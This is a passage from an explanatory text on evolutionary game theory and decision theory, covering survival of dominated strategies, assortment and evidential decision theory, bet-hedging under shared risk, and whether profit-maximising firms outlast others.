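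For example, suppose strategy A multiplies by 4 in one generation and by 1 in the next, B does the reverse, and D multiplies by 2.4 every time. A coin toss between A and B averages 2.5 in every generation, so the mixture dominates D. But over two generations, A and B each multiply by 4, while D multiplies by 5.76. D therefore wins if individuals can inherit only A, B or D, but loses if they can also inherit the habit of tossing a coin, because coin-tossers multiply by 6.25.

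Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, built a game in which the interaction between strategies produces the fluctuations. Three of the strategies, A, B and C, form a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each gets 1 against itself, 2.35 against the strategy it beats and 0 against the one it loses to. The fourth strategy, D, gets 1.1 against any of the three and 0 against itself, while they each get 0.1 against D. Choosing A, B or C with equal probability gives about 1.12 on average against any of the three and 0.1 against D, so it strictly dominates D.

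D still survives. When generations don't overlap, the shares of A, B and C swing ever more widely, so that most of the time one or two of them make up nearly the whole population. The average payoff is then at most about 1.09, while a rare D-player gets 1.1, so D's share grows. One of the other strategies always does better than D, but it is scarce at that moment and hardly raises the average. D dies out only if A, B and C start with exactly equal shares.

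In continuous time, the same payoffs make the swings shrink and D disappear, in line with Samuelson and Zhang's result. Viossat's explanation is that, over separate generations, a strategy's success depends on the average logarithm of its growth factor, and the logarithm, like the square root in the food example, rises less with each extra unit. The effect is small if each generation changes the population only slightly, and it occurs only if individuals cannot inherit a mixed strategy. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that if individuals can inherit mixed strategies, and every mixed strategy is present at the start, every strategy that is never a best reply dies out even in separate generations.

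They then let D compete with optimisers, agents that play the best reply to what the population did in the previous period instead of inheriting a fixed strategy. Suppose half the population are optimisers and half play D. The optimisers all make the same calculation, so they move together from A to the strategy that beats it, and so on round the cycle. An optimiser therefore gets 1 when it meets another optimiser, because both play the same strategy, and 0.1 when it meets a D-player, for an average of 0.55. A D-player gets 1.1 from optimisers and 0 from other D-players, which also averages 0.55. If either group grows beyond half, it does worse than the other, so selection keeps returning the population to equal numbers. Shorter periods do not help the optimisers.

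The optimisers choose well given their beliefs, but they fail because each wrongly expects the others to repeat last period's move every time. A single agent that foresaw the next step in the cycle would get 2.35 from each optimiser it met, or 1.225 on average. In this game, choosing consistently from poor forecasts can therefore do no better than always playing a dominated strategy.

### When agents switch strategies

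Economists often apply these equations to people who change their behaviour during their lives, so that a strategy spreads when people switch to it. Different switching rules lead to different dynamics. The table lists four well-known ones.

| Dynamic | What an agent does when it reconsiders its strategy | Does a strategy always die out if another pure strategy dominates it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Meets one other agent at random and copies it if it has a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference | Yes |
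| Best response | Switches to whatever strategy is best at the moment | Yes |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Considers every strategy, used or unused, and switches to those that pay more than the population average, more readily the more they pay | No |
| Smith | Considers every strategy, used or unused, and switches to those that pay more than its own, more readily the more they pay | No |

The last two rules seem sensible, and agents following the Smith rule never switch to something that currently pays less. Even so, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that any dynamic meeting four mild conditions lets a strictly dominated strategy survive in some game:

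- small changes in payoffs or in the population lead only to small changes in how agents switch;
- strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster, unless the population is at rest;
- the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium;
- if the best strategy at the moment is one that nobody uses, some agents take it up.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's simplest example starts from a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. Under the Smith rule, the population cycles permanently. They then add a fourth strategy, Twin, which plays exactly like Scissors. Agents have no reason to prefer either, so in time equal numbers use each. Finally, they subtract a small amount *d* from Twin's payoff. Scissors now strictly dominates Twin, but a small change in payoffs changes the cycle only slightly, so some agents keep playing Twin.

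The cycle keeps supplying Twin with new users. When Paper is common, Scissors has the highest payoff and Twin's is nearly as high. Paper-players who look through the list of strategies see that either would be much better, so they switch to both in similar numbers. Twin-players switch to Scissors slowly because they would gain only *d*, and the cycle brings in more Twin-players before all of them have left. Under the replicator dynamics, by contrast, Twin can gain users only through agents who meet a Twin-player. It therefore always gains slightly fewer new users per existing user than Scissors does, so the ratio of Twin-players to Scissors-players falls for ever.

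Twin can survive even when it is clearly worse. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations of this game, where a win is worth 1, at least 10% of the population repeatedly plays Twin under the Smith rule for handicaps *d* up to 0.31, and at least 1% does for *d* up to 0.66. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, the limits are 0.14 and 0.22. Twin does worse under that rule because agents compare its payoff with the population average, while under the Smith rule agents with very low payoffs accept almost any alternative.

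They needed a more artificial game to cover every dynamic that meets the four conditions, because some of these dynamics settle down in rock-paper-scissors. They also showed that small changes can undo the favourable results. A dominated strategy can survive if agents follow the replicator rule nine tenths of the time and the Smith rule the other tenth, or if they choose the best response but occasionally make errors.

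The result applies only where play keeps changing. If a population following one of these dynamics settles down, it does so at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two strategies, all these dynamics still lead to universal defection. Hofbauer and Sandholm also accept that agents will stop using a strategy if they notice it is dominated. Their claim concerns large, complicated games in which agents follow rules of thumb and cannot compare every strategy in every situation.

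### Copying that depends on numbers

*Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive under imitation, although the contrast in the table suggests that imitation removes them and that trying out unused strategies lets them survive. Standard models of imitation assume that an agent meets one other agent, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. According to Mertikopoulos and Viossat, this assumption comes from biology. The replicator dynamics began as a model of inheritance, in which a strategy's offspring are proportional to its numbers, and theorists later reinterpreted it as a model of copying.

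In one of their alternatives, an agent looks for someone who does things differently, and if the first person it meets uses its own strategy, it tries once more. It then copies the new strategy with a probability proportional to that strategy's payoff. Let two strategies have constant payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂, with *u*₁ the larger, and shares *x*₁ and *x*₂. An agent using strategy 1 finds a user of strategy 2 with probability *x*₂ at the first attempt and *x*₁*x*₂ at the second, or *x*₂(1 + *x*₁) in total. The flows in the two directions balance when

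*u*₂(1 + *x*₁) = *u*₁(1 + *x*₂).

If the worse strategy's payoff is 80% of the better one's, its share of the population stays at a third. It dies out only if its payoff is half the better one's or less. The worse strategy survives because users of the common strategy keep meeting one another, so they make more second attempts and get extra chances to switch.

Conformity can protect a dominated strategy more strongly. Suppose each agent meets three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and again copies it with a probability proportional to its payoff. If 90% of the population uses the worse strategy, most of the three will be using it about 97% of the time. The worse strategy then spreads to everyone, even if it pays only a third as much as the better one.

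In both examples, agents do not compare the new strategy's payoff with their own, so they sometimes switch to a worse one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore also considered agents who switch only to strategies that currently pay more. They proved that if the way these agents pick whom to copy favours either rare or common strategies, there are four-strategy games in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from a wide range of starting points. This requires play to keep cycling, as in Hofbauer and Sandholm's games.

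These results weaken the argument from competition among firms more than the argument from natural selection. When offspring inherit a strategy and generations overlap, the number of individuals using each strategy grows roughly as the replicator equation requires. But Alchian's firms copy practices that have visibly worked for others, and they may not consider each practice in proportion to how many firms use it.

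### When like meets like

All the models so far assume that individuals meet at random. In nature, relatives often live close together and cooperators may seek each other out, so individuals of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that, with assortment, selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, and he connected this with a dispute about what rational choice is.

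Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share *x* cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, while a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. With benefit *b* and cost *c*, the average payoffs are

cooperator: *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − *c*

defector: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*.

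The difference is *rb* − *c* for any value of *x*, so cooperators spread when *rb* > *c*. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators spread if *r* is above one third. If *r* is one half, cooperators who start as 1% of the population reach 50% after 9.2 units of time and eventually take over.

The dispute about rational choice is over how an agent should estimate what will follow from its act. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so the act counts as evidence about everything else, including what others will do. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the act would bring about. Suppose identical twins in separate rooms play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and nearly always choose alike.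 Under the evidential theory, each twin should cooperate, because a twin who cooperates can expect the other to have cooperated too, but under the causal theory each should defect, because neither twin's choice affects the other's and defecting yields 1 more whatever the other does.

Skyrms pointed out that average payoffs under assortment have the same form as evidential expected utilities. When *r* and *x* are both one half, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.75 and a defector's with probability 0.25, so cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. An evidential reasoner who knew these figures would assign those values to the two acts and cooperate. A causal reasoner who could not influence its partner would use a probability of one half for both acts, and would get 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. Selection therefore favours cooperation, as evidential theory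 recommends, although defection is the dominant act.

A defender of dominance reasoning can reply that assortment changes the payoffs, so selection acts on a different game. When *r* is one half, half of each individual's encounters are with its own type. Each payoff in the new game is the average of the payoff from those encounters and the original payoff against a randomly drawn partner.

| | Random partner cooperates | Random partner defects |
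|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, original game | 2 | −1 |
| Defect, original game | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, with assortment | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect, with assortment | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperation was dominated only because the game left out who meets whom. With assortment, cooperating strictly dominates defecting, so the replicator dynamics remove defectors, as Akin's proof implies.

Dominance reasoning compares two acts open to one individual with a given partner, while selection depends on how different individuals, with different partners, do on average. Cooperators do better on average because their partners cooperate more often, but each cooperator would still gain 1 by defecting once its partner's act is settled. If individuals choose their partners by reputation, cooperating gets an individual better partners, so the causal theory recommends it too. If like types meet only because they grew up near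 each other, cooperating has no effect on the partner. A later section discusses work by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull on which preferences would evolve under assortment.

Defecting is still advantageous for an individual that meets cooperators. A defector born into a family of cooperators gets 1 more than its siblings, and at first its line grows faster than theirs. Its descendants then grow up among other defectors and lose the benefits of meeting cooperators. If they could keep meeting cooperators as often as before, their line would keep growing faster, and cooperation would collapse as it does under random meeting. Assortment therefore protects cooperation only while it depends on how individuals actually behave, and not just on family resemblance or a signal that a defector could copy.

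## Does the best individual choice win when everyone faces the same risk?

A type can have more expected offspring than any other and still be almost certain to die out. This happens when a single event, such as a drought, can ruin all its members in the same generation. Such risk is shared, whereas independent risk strikes individuals separately, as when a hawk takes one vole and misses the next. Whether risk is shared or independent affects which type takes over, even if each individual faces the same odds in both cases.

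### Why average offspring can mislead

Suppose insects in a valley breed once and die. They can lay their eggs on high ground, where the eggs hatch only if the season is wet, or in hollows, where they hatch only if it is dry. The right choice yields three offspring and the wrong one none. Seasons are wet with probability 0.7, and the whole valley has the same weather.

Laying on high ground gives an insect the highest expected number of offspring, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, against 0.9 for laying in a hollow. But a type that always lays on high ground disappears in the first dry season, so its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A founder of this type still has 1,668 descendants on average after ten generations, because it has about a 3% chance of 59,049 descendants and about a 97% chance of none.

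Suppose each member of another type bets on wet with probability 0.7 and on dry with probability 0.3. If the type is numerous, about 70% of its members choose correctly in a wet season, so it multiplies by 2.1. In a dry season it multiplies by 0.9. Its expected growth factor is only 1.74, but over seven wet and three dry seasons its numbers rise 131-fold, or about 1.63-fold per generation.

To derive the general rule, let *G*ₜ be a type's growth factor in generation *t*. Its numbers after *T* generations are its starting numbers multiplied by *G*₁ × *G*₂ × … × *G*_T. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

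(1/*T*) ln(*N*_T/*N*₀) = (1/*T*)(ln *G*₁ + ln *G*₂ + … + ln *G*_T).

If each season's weather is independent of the others', the right-hand side approaches the expected value of ln *G* as *T* grows. This is the long-run growth rate. For the mixed type it is 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.3 ln 0.9 = 0.488, and *e*^0.488 is 1.63, which biologists call the geometric mean of the growth factors. For the type that always bets on wet, the long-run growth rate is minus infinity, because a single growth factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

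*Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (Fan, Tao and Li, 2022) applies the same steps to the ratio of the number of individuals of one type to the number of the other. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of generations, approaches the difference between the two types' long-run growth rates. The type with the higher rate therefore eventually makes up almost the whole population, even if the other has more offspring on average.

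The same formula gives a long-run growth rate of 0.7 ln(3*f*) + 0.3 ln(3(1 − *f*)) for a type of insect that bets on wet with probability *f*. This rate is highest when *f* = 0.7. The best probability of betting on wet equals the probability of wet weather, however many offspring a correct choice yields. Investors know a version of this calculation as the Kelly rule, which a later section covers.

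If each insect instead has its own local weather, still wet with probability 0.7, the result reverses. About 70% of a large population then has a wet season in every generation, so the type that always bets on wet multiplies by 2.1 per generation and the mixed type by 1.74.

| Type | Long-run growth factor, shared weather | Long-run growth factor, independent weather |
|---|---|---|
| Always bets on wet | 0 | 2.10 |
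| Bets on wet 70% of the time | 1.63 | 1.74 |

With independent weather, the pure type outnumbers the mixed one by more than six to one after ten generations. Individual luck still matters a little in small populations. The geneticist John Gillespie derived approximations for both cases, which Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, reports. Under shared risk, a type's fitness is its mean output minus half the variance. Under independent risk, it is the mean minus the variance divided by the population size. In a population of 1,000, the penalty for varying output is thus 500 times smaller when the risk is independent. (The approximations work best when growth factors stay close to 1.)

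### How bad the bad years must be

Shared risk does not always favour mixing. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) derive a condition for any two choices. It uses the ratio of offspring from one choice to offspring from the other, calculated for each kind of season and then averaged over the seasons. Mixing wins only if this average is above 1 whichever choice is the numerator.

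In the insect example, suppose a wrong choice leaves one offspring instead of none. The average ratio of dry-bettors' offspring to wet-bettors' is then 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 3, or about 1.13. This is above 1, so mixing still wins, but the best mix is 90% wet and 10% dry. If a wrong choice leaves 1.5 offspring on average, the ratio falls to 0.95, which is below 1, and the type that always bets on wet takes over.

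The same happens if the bet affects only a small part of an animal's reproduction. Fan and colleagues show that when the stakes are small enough, the type with the most expected offspring wins, even under shared risk. Suppose nine tenths of an insect's reproduction is fixed at a rate of one offspring per insect, and only the remaining tenth depends on the bet. The pure type then multiplies by 1.2 in wet seasons and 0.9 in dry ones. Its long-run average growth is a factor of 1.10 per season, compared with 1.07 for the 70/30 type. Shared risk therefore overturns the best individual choice only if the stakes are large enough. In the original insect example, where all of an insect's reproduction depends on the bet, mixing wins only if the right choice yields more than about 2.3 times as many offspring as the wrong one.

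### Coin-flipping

Biologists call it bet-hedging when a type gives up some expected offspring to make its growth steadier. In 1982 William Cooper and Robert Kaplan proposed that organisms might hedge by leaving some of their traits to chance, which they called "adaptive coin-flipping".

Cooper (2013) explains the idea with imaginary rabbits in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*. Half of all winters are snowy. White rabbits triple in snowy winters and stay at the same number in snowless ones, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of each kind, an all-white population grows 243-fold, and so does an all-dark one. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each year and grows 1,024-fold.

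This works only if the population returns to half white and half dark every year. If rabbits strictly inherit their colour, the white and dark lines each grow only 243-fold, so mixing them gains nothing. As with the coin-tossers in the previous section, the advantage depends on every rabbit inheriting an even chance of either colour. Some accident of development could decide each rabbit's colour, with genes setting only the odds.

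Cooper adds a case in which dark rabbits only double in their good winters. Over the ten winters, an all-dark population grows 32-fold and an all-white one 243-fold, but a population in which each rabbit has a 25% chance of being dark grows 298-fold. Dark rabbits average 1.5 offspring and white rabbits 2, so Cooper describes the dark ones as losers of a forced gamble. He calls their position "coin-flipping altruism" because they have poorer prospects while the population benefits.

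### Probability matching

Brennan and Lo connect such models with "probability matching", a habit that has long puzzled psychologists. When people guess a series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, many guess heads about 75% of the time. This makes them right on about 62.5% of the tosses, but they would be right on 75% if they always guessed heads. Researchers have also found probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and non-human primates.

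In Brennan and Lo's model, an animal chooses once between nesting in a valley and nesting on a plateau. Valley nests succeed if it is sunny, which has a probability of 75%, and plateau nests succeed if it rains. Brennan and Lo simulated five types, starting with ten animals of each. After 13 generations, the type that always chose the valley had grown to almost 16 million, while the matching type, which chose the valley 75% of the time, had about 31,000. It rained in the fourteenth generation, and the always-valley type died out. By the twenty-fifth, the matching type numbered 174 million, and its nearest rival, which chose the valley 90% of the time, had 7 million.

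The simulation also shows that a type can appear to be winning for a long time before it dies out. An observer who stopped watching after 13 generations would have concluded that selection favours the best individual choice.

The model is less convincing as an explanation of people's guesses. It produces exact matching only for particular payoffs, such as when a wrong choice leaves no offspring, although it produces some other mix of choices for a wider range. It also allows each animal only one choice. If an animal chose hundreds of times and its gains added up, good and bad luck would largely cancel within its lifetime, and its line would do better if it always chose the likelier outcome. A volunteer guessing coin tosses also makes many choices whose gains add up. The model could still explain the guesses if the volunteer's ancestors faced rarer and deadlier gambles and people now apply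 the inherited habit too widely, but the laboratory results do not test that assumption.

### Bet-hedging in a flask

Many organisms behave as if they hedged, but it is hard to show that a trait evolved because it hedges against risk. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) watched hedging evolve. They grew twelve populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, all from one ancestor, through 16 rounds that alternated between still and shaken broth. At the end of each round they spread cells on plates to form colonies. They excluded every colony that looked like the round's starting type, however well it had grown, and started the next round from a single colony with a new appearance.

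At first the populations met this demand by mutation, with a new mutant founding each round. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* reports that two of the twelve lines evolved a different solution at the ninth round. Genetically identical cells in these lines switched at random between growing a sugary capsule and going without, and so produced both opaque and translucent colonies. Whichever kind the researchers excluded, the other was already present. Both lines lasted through the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, in which the researchers always kept the ancestral appearance, evolved switching.

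Beaumont and colleagues sequenced the genome of one switcher and found nine mutations separating it from the original ancestor. The last, a one-letter change in the gene *carB*, caused the switching. Adding it to the switcher's immediate ancestor produced switching, and reversing it in the switcher stopped the switching. The earlier mutations also mattered. When the researchers repeated one round from the immediate ancestor, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts, compared with none of 138 from the original ancestor. The *carB* mutation also makes the original ancestor switch, but it lowers that cell's competitive fitness. *Repeated Phenotypic Evolution by Different Genetic Routes in Pseudomonas fluorescens SBW25* later examined how the two lines evolved the same behaviour through different genetic changes.

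To check that switching explained why the type persisted, Beaumont and colleagues reran the regime without counting the switcher's own variants as new, and new mutants drove it extinct every time. The regime was about as favourable to hedging as possible, since it destroyed the common type in every round. Each round also started from a single colony, which spared the switchers from competing with faster-growing bacteria that did not switch. Beaumont and colleagues say this competition would otherwise have eliminated them. The experiment therefore shows that hedging can evolve quickly under severe shared risk, but not how often such conditions occur in nature. They suggest that the immune system creates a similar risk for microbes, because it attacks whichever form it has learned to recognise.

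### Kuhle's doomed survivors

In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), the economist Wolfgang Kuhle built a model in which agents that maximise their own chance of survival die out for this reason. He introduces it with an example of two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. All the rational passengers board the well-maintained ferry, while irrational passengers board either. If the well-maintained ferry sinks and the leaking one does not, only irrational passengers survive.

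In the model, entrepreneurs choose between technologies A and B in every period. A is better with probability *P* > ½, and everyone who chose the worse technology goes out of business. Types differ in their probability φ of choosing A. Those with φ = 1 always choose A, which maximises their individual chance of survival. Kuhle calls them rational, and in the terms used here they are survival-maximisers. Because they all make the same choice, the probability that any of them remain after *t* periods is *P*ᵗ, which falls towards zero. For any type with φ between 0 and 1, a share φ survives when A is better and a share 1 − φ survives when B is better. Kuhle concludes that some of these agents survive to any date with certainty.

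This conclusion depends on having infinitely many agents of each type. Nobody in the model has offspring, so the number of each type can only fall. If *P* = 0.7 and the model starts with a million agents who always choose A and a million who choose it 70% of the time, each agent in the first group survives a period with probability 0.7 and each in the second with probability 0.58. After ten periods, about 28,000 of the first group and 4,300 of the second remain on average, but in 97% of cases none of the first group remains.

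In the long run, the number of mixers shrinks to about 0.54 times its size each period, so a million of them typically dwindle to one after about 23 periods. Doubling their starting number adds only about one period. In any finite population without births, both types eventually die out, though a larger group of mixers tends to last longer. With infinitely many agents, the mixers can keep shrinking forever without reaching zero.

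With births, the mixers' population no longer needs to be infinite. If each surviving mixer contributes at least 1.85 agents to the next period, itself included, a large finite population tends to grow. A contribution of three gives the earlier insect example. Kuhle's survival-maximisers, who always choose A, die out with or without births, because a bad period leaves none of them to breed.

Survival-maximisers eventually die out because a wrong choice is fatal to everyone who makes it. By Brennan and Lo's condition, if *P* is 0.7 and at least 43% of those who choose wrongly stay in business, the agents who always choose A have the highest long-run growth rate. In real competition, a firm with the second-best technology seldom has to close at once. Survival-maximisers also avoid dying out together if some of them work in a market with separate risks.

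The model has no safe option either. Kuhle suggests that if agents could survive for certain but had more offspring by taking risks, survival-maximisers would persist as a dwindling share of the population. We can check this by changing the insect example. Suppose an individual can either shelter, which guarantees survival but yields no offspring, or bet on wet, in which case it survives and has two offspring if it wins and dies if it loses. A type that always shelters maximises survival, and its numbers stay constant. A type whose members each bet with probability 0.55 multiplies by 2.1 in wet seasons and 0.45 in dry ones, or by 1.32 per generation in the long run. Starting from equal numbers, it typically outnumbers the sheltering type by about 16 to one after ten generations. This case is closer to most organisms than the ferry example is.

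Kuhle extends the argument to investors who all hold the market portfolio because it minimises their own risk of ruin. A deep enough crash closes all their funds at once. If investors instead each pick one asset at random, each is more likely to fail, but a few will hold an asset that escapes the crash. This again assumes infinitely many investors and assets, because a smaller fraction escapes a deeper crash.

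### A choice that looks irrational

So far the losing choice has been risky, and a cautious person might have avoided it anyway. The economist Arthur Robson gave an example in 1996 in which caution is no excuse. Okasha describes it as a choice between two lotteries over offspring:

- In lottery A, one coin toss decides for everyone. Either they all have nine offspring or they all have one.
- In lottery B, each individual has its own coin toss and has either 8.5 offspring or one.

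(The figure of 8.5 offspring can be read as an average.) Any individual who prefers more offspring to fewer should choose A, since the chances are the same and the better outcome is larger. Decision theorists say that A stochastically dominates B. But everyone who chooses A gets the same outcome, so the A type multiplies by 9 or by 1 with equal chances each generation, and its long-run growth factor is the square root of 9, which is 3. In a large population that chooses B, individual outcomes average out, so the population multiplies by 4.75 every generation. After ten generations, the B type typically outnumbers the A type by about a hundred to one.

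Strict dominance in a game, covered in the previous section, compares two acts state by state. Because stochastic dominance compares only the individual's odds, it doesn't account for whether one individual's good luck coincides with everyone else's, which is what Robson's example depends on.

### Does this count against rational choice?

Cooper thought such cases might count against classical decision theory. In *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989), he argued that acts that are irrational under the theory can be adaptive, such as betting on one event while knowing that another is more likely. An insect that lays its eggs in a hollow makes such a bet. One interpretation he suggested is that the theory is wrong or at least incomplete, and that evolutionary theory should supply a more general account of rational choice.

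In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Alan Grafen rejects the premise that these organisms choose badly. He argues that biologists have been counting offspring when they should measure them as a share of the population. One offspring born into a population of ten is 10% of it, while a thousand born into a population of a million are only 0.1%. An individual's contribution to later generations depends on this share, so Grafen proposes that individuals maximise their expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

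In the shared-weather example, if a share *f* of the insects bets on wet, the average insect has 3*f* offspring in a wet season and 3(1 − *f*) in a dry one. A wet-bettor's expected relative success is therefore 0.7 × 3/(3*f*), or 0.7/*f*, and a dry-bettor's is 0.3/(1 − *f*).

| Share of the population betting on wet | Expected relative success of a wet-bettor | Expected relative success of a dry-bettor |
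|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 3.00 |

When 90% bet on wet, a dry-bettor does better by this measure because its offspring arrive when there are few others, even though it expects only 0.9 offspring against a wet-bettor's 2.1. When 70% bet on wet, neither choice does better than the other, and the long-run growth rate is also at its highest. Grafen uses a theorem by the biologist John McNamara to show that the same strategy is best by both criteria in a wide class of models.

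Grafen uses this to reject coin-flipping altruism. In Cooper's population of three white rabbits to one dark, the average rabbit has 2.5 offspring after a snowy winter and 1.25 after a snowless one. A white rabbit's expected relative success is half of 3/2.5 plus half of 1/1.25, which is 1. A dark rabbit's is half of 1/2.5 plus half of 2/1.25, also 1. The dark rabbits have fewer offspring on average but sacrifice no expected relative success.

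Grafen also objects to explaining an individual's behaviour as bet-hedging. Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally likely, and a mother can divide her effort between offspring suited to each. Mothers of one type always divide it equally. Each mother of another type tosses a coin and puts all her effort into one kind of offspring. Her own output is far more variable, but across many such mothers about half their effort goes to each kind, so the two types do equally well. Variation in the output of the whole type does matter, but Grafen points out that a type does not make decisions.

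Grafen's result requires that whenever two strategies can arise by mutation, every probabilistic mixture of them can too. He grants that this is untrue but often considers it a reasonable assumption. The assumption changes Robson's case. In a population that always chose lottery B, an individual choosing A would have an expected relative success of 5/4.75, or about 1.05, so Grafen's criterion favours some A-choosers. If mixtures are available, the type with the highest long-run growth rate chooses A about 7% of the time. Selection still favours choosing B, the dominated lottery, most of the time, but in that population both lotteries give equal expected relative success, so no individual could do better by switching.

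Grafen's measure explains less well why an individual should mix. When 70% of the insects bet on wet, an individual that maximises expected relative success is indifferent between wet, dry and tossing a weighted coin. If it and its descendants always bet on wet, the line dies out in the next dry season. Its expected share of the population stays constant only because a small chance of a very large share balances the growing chance of none. Grafen's measure identifies the mix that selection favours, and the long-run growth rate explains why types that keep to that mix outlast those that do not.

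To assess the dispute, Okasha asks when an organism that maximises expected utility would make the choices selection favours. If all risk is independent, its utility should be its number of offspring. If all risk is shared, its utility should be the logarithm of that number, the function Daniel Bernoulli proposed for the utility of money in 1738. When both kinds of risk are present, no utility that depends only on an organism's own offspring leads to the favoured choices, as Robson's lotteries show. The economist Philip Curry pointed out in 2001 that maximising expected utility does lead to them if utility depends on relative number of offspring, as in Grafen's account.

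Robson and Curry therefore agree about which type wins but disagree about how to describe what it maximises. Okasha doubts that organisms could track relative success, since it depends on how many offspring everyone else has. Evolution may instead have produced organisms that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and whose choices would sometimes violate expected utility theory. He contrasts this with help for relatives, where evolution could restore individual rationality simply by making animals care about their kin. His doubt applies mainly to animals that adjust their choices to circumstances, since an insect that inherits the right probability of making each choice does not need to track anything.

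Okasha also finds that selection more closely matches rival theories of choice, in which people weight outcomes by something other than their true probabilities. McNamara showed that the strategy favoured by selection also maximises average offspring under distorted odds, which give extra weight to states in which the population does badly. For the 70/30 insects, the weight on wet is proportional to 0.7/2.1 and the weight on dry to 0.3/0.9. Both ratios equal 1/3, so the insects behave as if wet and dry seasons were equally likely. The match is in mathematical form, and Okasha leaves open whether evolution explains the specific departures from expected utility theory that economists observe in people.

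Birch, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, suggests treating Robson's case as a conflict of interest between an organism and its genes. An investor with shares in many companies may want each of them to pay to avoid a risk that threatens them all, even if paying is bad for any single company. A gene with many bearers is similar, because bad luck that strikes them independently averages out. On this reading, selection favours lottery B because selection acts on the gene's total output, and an individual that prefers A is not mistaken about its own prospects.

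Whether this affects human choices is uncertain. Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson have speculated that people fear epidemics and air accidents more than bad driving or a poor diet because risks outside a person's control tend to be shared. Birch thinks the idea deserves testing, which would require finding out how often animals face a choice between shared and independent risks, and which kind they choose.

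## Do firms that maximise profit outlast the others?

A firm can keep its profit or pay it to its owners, and only the money it keeps can cover later losses. Alchian and Friedman left this choice out when they argued that profit keeps firms alive. In Dutta and Radner's model of it, firms that maximise profit are certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some less profitable firms may last for ever. Other economists have found that selection favours profit-maximisers when firms grow by reinvesting. The answer therefore depends on how firms grow, how they fail, and whether one counts the surviving firms or the money they hold.

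### Cash, withdrawals and bankruptcy

A firm in Dutta and Radner's model starts with an amount of cash *y*. Its earnings arrive continuously and at random, with a yearly mean of *m* and a variance of *s*, and earnings in one month don't help predict earnings in the next. The entrepreneur who runs the firm decides when to withdraw cash for the investors and himself. If the cash reaches zero, the firm closes for good.

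Suppose the entrepreneur withdraws a constant amount *w* per year. If *m* is greater than *w*, the firm's cash tends to grow, and the probability that it never goes bankrupt is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

If *w* equals or exceeds *m*, the probability is zero. The difference *m* − *w* is the average amount of cash the firm adds each year. Doubling that amount, doubling the starting cash or halving the variance all have the same effect on survival. For a firm with mean earnings of £2 million, a variance of 4 and £2 million in starting cash, the formula gives these results:

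| Withdrawals per year | Chance of never going bankrupt |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| £1 million | 63% |
| £2 million | 0 |

A firm that withdraws £2 million pays out all of its average earnings. Its cash has no tendency to grow, so it rises and falls until it reaches zero. A firm that withdraws £1 million faces most of its risk of failure in the early years, before its cash has grown. If it started with £10 million instead of £2 million, it would have a 99% chance of lasting for ever.

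An entrepreneur who only wants the firm to survive withdraws nothing. He picks the available line of business with the highest ratio of mean to variance. For example, he prefers a mean of 2 with a variance of 4 to a mean of 3 with a variance of 12, because the first gives the firm an 86% chance of lasting and the second only 63%. But he never pays his investors, so nobody who wants a return would finance him.

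Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, with later withdrawals discounted at the market rate of interest. If they defined it as earnings, a firm that maximised profit would never withdraw anything either, because bankruptcy ends a firm's earnings.

### Why the profit-maximiser fails

Keeping cash in a firm protects the owners' future withdrawals by making bankruptcy less likely, but each extra pound adds less protection than the one before. Below a certain level of cash, which Dutta and Radner call *b\**, another pound is worth more in the firm than in the owners' hands, so a profit-maximiser withdraws nothing. Above *b\**, it pays out the excess at once. For the firm in the table, with an interest rate of 10%, their formula gives a *b\** of about £5.6 million.

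The firm's cash therefore never rises above *b\**. Whenever it is at that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it recovers. This chance may be small, but it never shrinks and the firm faces it repeatedly, so the firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually. A firm that steadily withdraws less than it earns may avoid bankruptcy, because its cash keeps growing and it would take ever longer runs of losses to exhaust it.

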